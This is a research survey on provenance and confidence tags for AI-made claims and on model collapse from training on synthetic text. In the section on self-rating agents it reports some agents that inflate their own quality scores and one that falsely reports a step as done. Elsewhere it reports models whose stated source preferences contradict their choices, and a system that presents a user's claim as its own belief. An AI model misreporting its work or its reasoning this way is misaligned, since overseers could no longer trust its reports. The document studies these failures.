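Ranking entities by error rate and number of uses worked worse than ignoring shared entities. Across two sets of new documents, it left 4.0–4.7 percentage points more errors than the plan that modelled the errors together. A simpler plan, which treats errors as independent but gives credit only for complete repairs, did slightly better than the joint model. Maintainers therefore don't need an elaborate model of how errors combine, as long as they count a fact as repaired only when it is fully corrected.

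Better confidence scores didn't always help either. Having a second model check GPT-4.1's facts against the documents improved the ranking of right and wrong facts from an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.930. But when only a tenth of the facts could be checked, the better ranking led to just 9 extra repairs, which was no clear benefit. Errors already made up 98.5% of the queue under the original ranking, so there was little room for improvement. When the researchers removed wrong facts until 80% of the remainder were right, the better ranking led to 56 extra repairs with the same share of facts checked. Good confidence scores may therefore be more useful in a database with fewer errors.

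All these figures assume that reviewers never make mistakes, and they count deletions as repairs. In one comparison, the second model's check led to more repairs overall but fewer corrected facts, because reviewers deleted more of the facts they found to be wrong.

### Choosing words from the tag

A system can also use a tag to decide how firmly to state a claim. In Cochinescu's trial (*Truth for Believable AI*, 2026), a program looked up the wording in a table of provenance and confidence.

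| Where the claim came from | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | Decline to answer | Strong hedge | Assert |
| A retrieved document | Strong hedge | Mild hedge | Assert |
| A rule applied to other claims | Decline to answer | Strong hedge | Mild hedge |
| The user | Strong hedge | Mild hedge | Mild hedge |
| Comparison: provenance ignored | Strong hedge | Mild hedge | Assert |

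The test used one very small model, with half a billion parameters, and 60 facts about capital cities and continents. In 120 scripted conversations, simulated users asked questions, repeated them and offered corrections, many of which were false. When the system asserted every answer, 8.7% of its answers were confident falsehoods. Using confidence without provenance accounted for most of the improvement, lowering the rate to 3.05%. With the full table, the rate was 1.82%. Cochinescu had decided beforehand that provenance would need to make a difference of two percentage points, so the difference of 1.2 points counted as a failure.

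The extra caution also led the system to cast doubt on claims it could have asserted, since answers with a mild hedge were right 97% of the time. A version that set its wording by confidence alone separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well. These results don't rule out a benefit from provenance in larger systems, because 60 facts are too few to settle such small differences.

The system's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better when they were based on agreement between repeated samples (AUROC 0.66) than on the model's token probabilities (0.41). The second figure is worse than guessing, although again there were too few facts to be sure. In one case the model gave a former capital as the current one with a token probability of 0.94.

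The wording also left out the part of the tag that recorded a claim's origin. When a claim came from the user, the reply used "I believe" and didn't mention the user. The system had stored the origin correctly, but anyone who read the reply would have taken the claim for the model's own view.

### Whether models act on tags

A model that receives a tag can misjudge how reliable the source is, or judge it correctly and then ignore that judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that separates these two failures, and reports that the second is common.

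*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on scenarios in which two observers disagree, for example about where something is, and one has a better record of past reports. The researchers then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. A model that relied entirely on the records would always change its answer, a difference of 100 percentage points, while one that ignored them would show a difference of zero.

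| Model | Identified the better source | Change in answers after the swap | Correct when a trusted check settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 99.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 100% |

All six models could name the better source, but they differed greatly in whether source quality affected their answers. The disputes had no correct answer, so a small change in a model's answer is not in itself an error. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded much more to whether reports were independent of each other, which hardly affected GPT-6 Sol. The same tag can therefore lead two models to opposite conclusions.

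The last column is more encouraging for tag designers. When the scenario included a trusted check of the disputed fact, 11 of the 13 models were right at least 96% of the time, and only the two smallest failed. A clear verification status may be much more useful than a source grade when the reader is a model.

Instructions can also change how a model uses a tag. Zhang and colleagues gave three Qwen models the evidence as a structured record, then added a rule for how to weigh it. Adding the rule made the two larger models' answers 39 and 47 points more sensitive to the sources' records. This fits the earlier findings that Jiao and colleagues' labels, which came with a rule, worked, while some models ignored Kwon's warning, which came without a rule.

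Repeating a claim can sway many models. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product. The models generally preferred a table attributed to a government body over one from a newspaper, and both over one from an individual or a social media account. But when the social media table appeared twice, attributed to the same account both times, all 13 switched to it. The preference moved by 30 points on average.

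When two accounts shared a single table, the average shift was only 6 points, so most of the effect came from the repeated text rather than the number of sources. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't remove it. More training plus an instruction cut it by 78–79% in one small model.

A pipeline can avoid much of this problem by merging copies before a model sees them. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) does this by grouping retrieved records that depend on the same source before the model writes its answer. In Kellmouth, the council's page and the local website that copied the knowledge base's date are separate documents, so grouping would work only if the provenance showed where the website got the date.

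Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict what it will do. Schuster and colleagues found that models' stated preferences were the opposite of their choices in 38 of 195 comparisons. Similarly, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can check a suggested answer and explicitly reject it, but still follow it in its final reply. If a claim is known to be false, it is therefore safer for software to withhold it from a model than to include it with a warning.

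### When agents rate themselves

Some systems assign jobs by comparing the quality scores that agents report about themselves. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated ten agents, three of which overstated their quality enough to have the highest scores. Choosing the highest score always selected one of those three. The average quality of the work was 0.55 with this method, 0.68 with random selection, and 0.95 with selection by verified quality.

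The last figure is high by design, because the simulation used each agent's true quality as its verified score. Self-reported scores did worse than random choice in 10 of 36 variations of the settings, mainly when at least 30% of the agents inflated their scores by a large amount.

A small test with real models provides only limited evidence. It offered a choice of three versions of Claude for ten tasks. The worst version, which was told to answer in one or two sentences, had the highest self-reported score. Choosing by that score gave an average mark of 8.90 out of 10, compared with 9.30 for random choice. Choosing by verified quality also gave 9.30, so verification brought no gain over chance. Claude Sonnet marked all the answers, including its own. The inflated score was part of the experiment's design, so the test doesn't show that models exaggerate on their own.

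Prakash's remedy for agents also suits claims. Every quality score has a field that records who established it: the agent itself, the system that observed its work, a named third party or an outside benchmark. A program can then ignore self-reported scores or give them less weight. The first confidence figure in the Kellmouth tag would pass such a filter because it came from 200 checked dates, not from the extractor's own rating of "high".

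Agents can also wrongly report that they have finished a job. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, gave a small model the task of approving a supplier. The model reported six steps as done, but one lacked the required evidence. When self-review was the only check, the workflow accepted the report and closed the case. A separate program that compared each step with its evidence kept the case open.

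A stricter rule, which blocked a decision whenever a required type of document was missing, did badly outside the setting it was written for. On a first set of synthetic cases prepared elsewhere, Salas found that it blocked every incomplete case but also every complete one. Like Raja's 4.8%, this result shows why a trial needs to report how many sound claims a system lets through.

### Costs, authors and missed errors

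The computing costs were small wherever anyone measured them.

| Trial | Who writes the tag | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raja | Software records the chain, and audits set the grades | None measured |
| Choudhary | The model that creates the claim | About $0.30 for the whole graph, and about a tenth of the graph's storage on top of what a plain list of sources would take |
| Lin and colleagues | The extractor, a second model, and a ranking program trained on labelled facts | About 620–670 tokens per fact for the second model's check |
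| Cochinescu | Software records the origin and calculates confidence from the model's outputs | Eight extra answers from the model for each new fact |

Lin and colleagues also estimate that the second model used between 69,000 and 199,000 tokens for each human review it saved on GPT-4.1's facts, depending on the budget. That would cost roughly 14 to 40 cents at $2 per million tokens, the input price that Choudhary quotes for Claude Sonnet 5. A person's time would usually cost more, but the second model saves no reviews when the original ranking is already good enough.

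Koutras, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Need a Map*, propose a shared store of facts about datasets, each recorded with its provenance and a confidence figure. An agent given part of this store read a fifth to a third fewer tokens and answered just as accurately. It read less because it didn't have to work out the same facts again, so the result doesn't show that the provenance or confidence fields were useful.

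No trial measured how much time people would spend reviewing withheld claims, which is likely the largest burden. Raja's system withheld at least 90% of claims in every test, and the simulation did not account for the reviewer's time.

How far a field can be trusted depends partly on whether a program or a model writes it. Cochinescu's program logged every change to its stored beliefs, and all 42 of its acknowledged revisions matched a logged change. The design guaranteed this match, which is useful to an auditor, but it didn't guarantee that the changes were right. The system accepted 42% of the false corrections that the test counted, mostly about facts it had not yet stored. Only a model can report which evidence it treated as sufficient, so the field for that evidence needs an audit like Choudhary's.

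Tagging could not catch some errors. During Choudhary's work, the software that ran the model printed a notice that it had reached its usage limit. The system saved this notice as the model's answer to 1,123 prompts, and two builds of the graph came out with nothing extracted. No receipt could reveal the problem, but a simple rule against saving empty graphs caught it. That rule missed 13 later refusals from a content filter because each affected only a small part of a graph.

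Tags also can't help with claims that were never extracted. The five configurations that Lin and colleagues tested found only 35% of the benchmark's 17,284 facts between them. A reviewer checking the stored claims won't see the rest. When two of the models extracted facts from 50 of the documents again, they recovered 54 more.

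## Model collapse: proofs, training experiments and counts of machine text

Articles from an AI-built knowledge base can end up in the training data of later models, and those models may write the next articles. Proofs and small experiments show that repeating this cycle can cause model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety. Researchers disagree about how serious collapse will be when developers train on a mix of human and machine-made text.

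### Why rare cases vanish first

A model can lose variety without making anything a reader would call a mistake. Take a "model" that is just a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, fitted to 100 measurements. The true curve has mean μ and variance σ², where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Maximum likelihood, a standard method, picks the curve under which the measurements are most probable. The variance of that curve is:

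v = (1/n) × Σ (x − m)²

Here n is 100 and m is the average of the measurements. The result tends to be too small, because m fits these particular measurements better than the true mean does. The shortfall follows from an identity:

Σ (x − m)² = Σ (x − μ)² − n × (m − μ)²

The first term on the right is nσ² on average. The average of n measurements has a variance of σ²/n, so the second term is σ² on average. That leaves (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n gives an expected variance of 0.99σ².

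We then draw 100 new values from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, fit a second curve, and repeat the process. Each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, so about 37% of it is left after 100 rounds.

Most sequences fall below this average because it is pulled up by a few in which the variance happens to grow. The median sequence keeps only about 13% of its variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by a single sequence, since developers can't afford to train many and average them.

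Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, state a theorem that the variance still collapses to zero with probability 1. The random changes multiply, so a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original variance.

According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024), the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a million measurements per round, the expected variance after 100 rounds would still be 99.99% of the original.

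They also studied a model that learns how often each word occurs and then writes a text of the same length for the next model. A word that occurs once in a long text has a 37% chance of being missing from the next one, and no later model can bring it back. Their formula gives these approximate chances that a word is still in use:

| Occurrences in the original text | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
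|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

A fact that appears only on the Kellmouth council's page is like a word in the first row. Real language models do much more than count words, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how fast they would lose such a fact.

Shumailov and colleagues call this kind of loss statistical approximation error, which would disappear with unlimited data. They name two other sources of error. Functional expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the true distribution, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the limits of the training procedure and would remain even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. All three can build up over the generations.

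### Replacing old data or adding to it

In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then read every block of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64. They trained the next model on the resulting artificial collection, which was the same size as the original. They repeated this for several generations, in five separate runs.

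The researchers measured each generation's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained only on machine-made text, did worse. The paper describes the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise of 20 to 28 points or a rise from 20 to 28.

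When each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, the loss was minor. But these models also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original articles may not account for the whole difference.

In one example, the researchers prompted the models with a passage about medieval church towers. The ninth-generation model continued it with text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

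The first version of this experiment discards all earlier data after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared that with keeping everything. They began with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. Each round adds T data points whose random noise has variance σ². If new data replace the old, the expected squared error of the nth model is:

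σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

If the data accumulate, it is:

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up 1/i of the training data at that point, so its noise shifts the fit by only 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives each model's error as a multiple of the first model's.

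| Training data | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newest batch | 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| Only the newest model's output, but more of it each round | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| Everything so far | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

In the last row, the error stays bounded even though real data make up only 1% of the total by round 100 and their share keeps falling towards zero.

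Language models showed a similar pattern. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The table gives the loss on test stories, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

| Model | First round | Round 4, everything kept | Round 4, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
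| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Models trained on all the data kept from earlier rounds also had more data to learn from. To control for this, the researchers trained the GPT-2 model on a growing dataset generated entirely by its predecessor. Its loss still rose to 2.18 by the fourth round, so the amount of data can't explain the whole benefit of keeping earlier data.

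The loss also depends on the temperature at which a model generates text. At a lower temperature, which makes the model favour its most probable words, replacing the data raised the loss to 5.82 by the fourth round, compared with 1.75 when the data accumulated.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this test, so the experiment compares a fixed starting collection with later copies, not human writing with machine writing. Accumulation protected images less well than text. In models trained on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses became rare in their output.

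### The dispute over mixed data

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, because developers don't delete existing web data after training a model, and they use more data and filter it better with each generation. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on the accumulation study, so it doesn't independently confirm that work.

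A review of 28 papers found eight different definitions of model collapse. Some researchers mean that the error grows without limit, others mean any increase in error, and others mean that rare cases disappear. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

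Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long a complete collapse would take. In a simple model with a fixed list of possible outcomes, the expected number of rounds until only one is left is proportional to the sample size times the entropy, a measure of variety. They calculate that with as much text as the web contains, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a complete collapse. Rare words would disappear much sooner, as the table of word counts suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this and expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how quickly.

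Other researchers find harm even when human and machine-made data are mixed. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examined how machine-made data changes the usual gains from more training data, and found that models can lose skills they once had. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, later in 2024) showed in a regression setting that ever larger training sets can stop helping if as little as 1% of the data is machine-made. It also found that larger models can make the problem worse.

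A simple average shows how a small share can have this effect. If 1% of the measurements are ten units too high, the average will be about 0.1 units too high, however many measurements there are. That error may be too small to matter. The two sides' results are compatible because a model's error can stay bounded even when more data no longer reduces it.

The kind of machine-made text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained models on mixtures of natural and synthetic text. Textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch often made the results worse, especially when there was little data. Most of the benefits came from text that a model had rephrased. The study covered only one round of training, so it provides little evidence about errors that build up over many generations.

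*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from each other's output. It proves that a model collapses if it receives no information from any stable source, and that any model learning from it, directly or through other models, collapses too. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if every source behind that data is stable. To apply this result to a web page, a developer would have to know which model wrote it and what that model had learned from.

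### Lost variety and false records

Collapse studies mostly measure lost variety and prediction error, not false claims that a system has stored as facts. A test loss averages over many tokens, so changing the date of one footbridge would barely affect it. Of the eight definitions of collapse, the appearance of invented data comes closest to covering false claims, but it refers to text unlike anything in the original collection, so it would miss a false but ordinary date such as "March 2021".

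The church-tower example shows that a model can make false claims without having collapsed. Before any training on machine-made text, the model had already described an 18th-century church "which dates from the late 19th century". Conversely, a collapsed model could keep repeating a few true sentences.

The remedies can also conflict. Keeping all the old data protects variety, but it also keeps old errors, such as "vegetative electron microscopy", in the training data.

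### What a checker adds

Developers often filter machine-made data before training on it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this with a checker that has an imperfect idea of the right answer. It accepts a data point with inputs x and value y if:

|y − the checker's own prediction| ≤ r × (size of x) + s

Here r is how far the checker's knowledge might be from the truth, and s allows for ordinary noise. The checker only answers yes or no, without revealing its prediction. But it has to add information that the model lacks, and the proof assumes that the truth lies within the range the checker considers possible.

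In the first round, filtering reduces random error by removing values that are far off, but it also introduces the checker's bias. The model improves if the reduction in random error is larger than the added bias.

Over many rounds, the model's estimate converges on the checker's estimate. For example, if the true value is 10, the checker's estimate is 11, the model's estimate starts at 8, and each round halves the distance between the two estimates, the model's estimate passes 10 and approaches 11.

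| Round | Model's value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 10.81 | 0.81 |
| Limit | 11 | 1 |

The model is best after two rounds and then gets worse, though it still ends up better than it started. A checker that believed the value was 14 would eventually make the model worse than it was at the start. In the proof, a stricter checker changes only how fast the model reaches the checker's belief, so the model ends up at the truth only if the checker is unbiased.

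Yi and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on only 500 real images, had it produce new ones, kept the 10% that a checker rated most realistic for each digit, and retrained. They scored the images by their distance from real ones, so lower is better. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.2, close to the 17.6 of one trained directly on 60,000 real images. Without a checker, the images deteriorated badly. The best checker was trained on all 60,000 real images, so the improvement drew on real data that the generator was not trained on. Checkers trained on fewer images improved the generator less or even made it worse.

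A second test used news summaries. The program kept the machine summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones, and successive models improved for several rounds before levelling off. Counting shared words is a poor check of facts, because a summary with the wrong year could still score well.

A checker with access to the right answer can also be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a checker that accepts any answer within a fixed distance of the truth. A narrower limit makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer for training. When training could adjust only some of the model's parameters, tightening the limit first reduced the error and then increased it.

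They also found that some randomness in the generated answers can help. Suppose the truth is 10, a model's answers centre on 12, and the checker accepts anything from 9 to 11. The table compares two such models, assuming their answers follow a bell curve.

| Spread of the answers (standard deviation) | Share accepted | Average accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 10.04 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 10.81 |

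The widely spread answers fall on both sides of the truth, so the accepted ones average close to it, while the second model's accepted answers are nearly all too high. Sheen and Zhou show that each round of checking reduces the original error by a roughly constant factor when training can adjust every parameter and the limit is narrow compared with the spread.

For the footbridge, a checker would need the contractor's invoice or some other evidence. A second model that shares the first one's mistakes adds no such evidence. The result of Yi and colleagues suggests that if this second model approved training data round after round, it would pull later models towards those mistakes.

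### Labels that hide what matters

Machine-made labels can cause damage before anyone trains the final model. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied screening, in which a program ranks many variables by how closely each is related to the outcome and keeps only those ranked highest. If a model supplies the outcomes, the program ranks the variables by their relation to that model's guesses. When each model learns from the previous model's labels, the ranking drifts and relevant variables drop out.

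In the simplest version of their proof, each generation multiplies the original signal, on average, by the ratio of observations to variables. With 100 observations and 1,000 variables, a tenth of the signal is left after one generation and a hundredth after two. Eventually the program selects variables at random. If three variables matter and the program keeps 100 of the 1,000, the chance that it keeps all three is then about 0.1%.

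The researchers also ran an experiment with 71 real observations and 4,088 measurements of gene activity. With all three ranking methods, the selected variables moved away from those that would have been chosen using real labels. Predictions became worse even when the final model learned from real labels, because it couldn't use variables the program had already discarded.

Using real labels for half of the observations helped, as did keeping all the earlier data, but neither is guaranteed to work. If related variables have pushed the relevant ones down the ranking, more data makes the wrong ranking more certain.

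The same mistake could occur in a claim pipeline. Suppose a program learns from another model's ratings which features of a page signal a doubtful date. If those ratings don't depend on the word "Posted", the program may discard that feature, and later training on a clerk's corrections couldn't restore it.

### How much text is machine-written

How much this matters depends on the amount of machine-made text, which is hard to count because most of it is unlabeled. The counts below are from 2024 to early 2026, so current shares may be quite different.

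Graphite, a search marketing company, examined 65,000 English-language web articles in 2025. A detector classed about half of those published since November 2024 as mainly machine-written. It had wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had a model write. A simple correction uses both error rates:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

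For a flagged share of 50%, the correction gives 48%. It assumes that the error rates hold for the whole web, but a detector may miss machine text more often when a person has edited it or a newer model wrote it.

People may not read a representative sample of published articles. In a companion study of Google's search results, Graphite classed only about 14% of the articles as machine-written.

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, set their detectors to flag 1% of older articles, which people had almost certainly written. The detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles from August 2024. If exactly 5% were flagged, false alarms would account for about one of those five percentage points. The overall estimate would still be useful, but if a developer deleted every flagged article, about a fifth of the deleted articles would be human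 work.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) estimated language model use in biomedical abstracts without judging individual texts. They looked for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared. The excess implied that people had used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. The true share could be higher, because model-assisted abstracts without any of these words don't add to the estimate. The estimate also includes abstracts in which a model only improved the English.

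False references are easier to count because a person can look each one up. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, reported 100 invented citations in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That is about 1% of the papers, which is again a minimum because people examined only the references that software flagged.

The first three counts are about who or what wrote the text, and only the last is about whether something in it is false. None measures how much machine-made text developers train on, because developers filter what they collect.

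### Admitting data by origin or by checking

A developer can decide what to train on by asking who wrote a text or by asking whether it passes a check.

The best argument for using a text's origin is that checking claims one at a time can't reveal what is missing. A thousand accurate machine-written articles about famous bridges would all pass such checks, but a model trained on them might still never learn that Kellmouth has a bridge. A developer who knows where each text came from can limit the machine-made share and preserve a collection of human writing. This requires no judgement about truth, so it also protects against errors that no available checker would notice. Shumailov and colleagues call for continued access to human-made data and suggest that AI companies share information about provenance.

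This policy depends on good records. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists watermarks as one way to filter out synthetic data, but much machine-made text has none, and detectors make the mistakes described above. Pages from before ChatGPT are the easiest to classify, but they contain nothing about later events. Excluding all machine-made text would remove useful rephrasings and still leave in human errors, such as the Iranian mistranslation behind "vegetative electron microscopy".

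The argument for checking claims against evidence is that text doesn't cause the harm just because a machine wrote it. Filtered synthetic data improved the digit generator, and models can learn safely from synthetic data if its sources are stable. Checking also catches human mistakes and works on text of unknown origin. It is most reliable when a program can test the answer, for example by running code.

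Checking is weaker where evidence is scarce, as it often is for the rare facts that collapse removes first. Checking can even speed up their removal. Yi and colleagues note that their image checker disproportionately rejected the kinds of digits that were hard to generate. A fact-checker that rejected every claim it couldn't confirm would likewise favour well-documented subjects.

Developers can use both origin and checking. Origin is better for deciding how much machine-made text to include and which human text to preserve, while checking is better for choosing among the machine-made texts. Developers also need to compare the accepted collection with the original to see whether rare subjects have disappeared.

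This works only if each article keeps its record of origin, because people who later collect the article for training can't reliably tell from the text alone that a machine wrote it.
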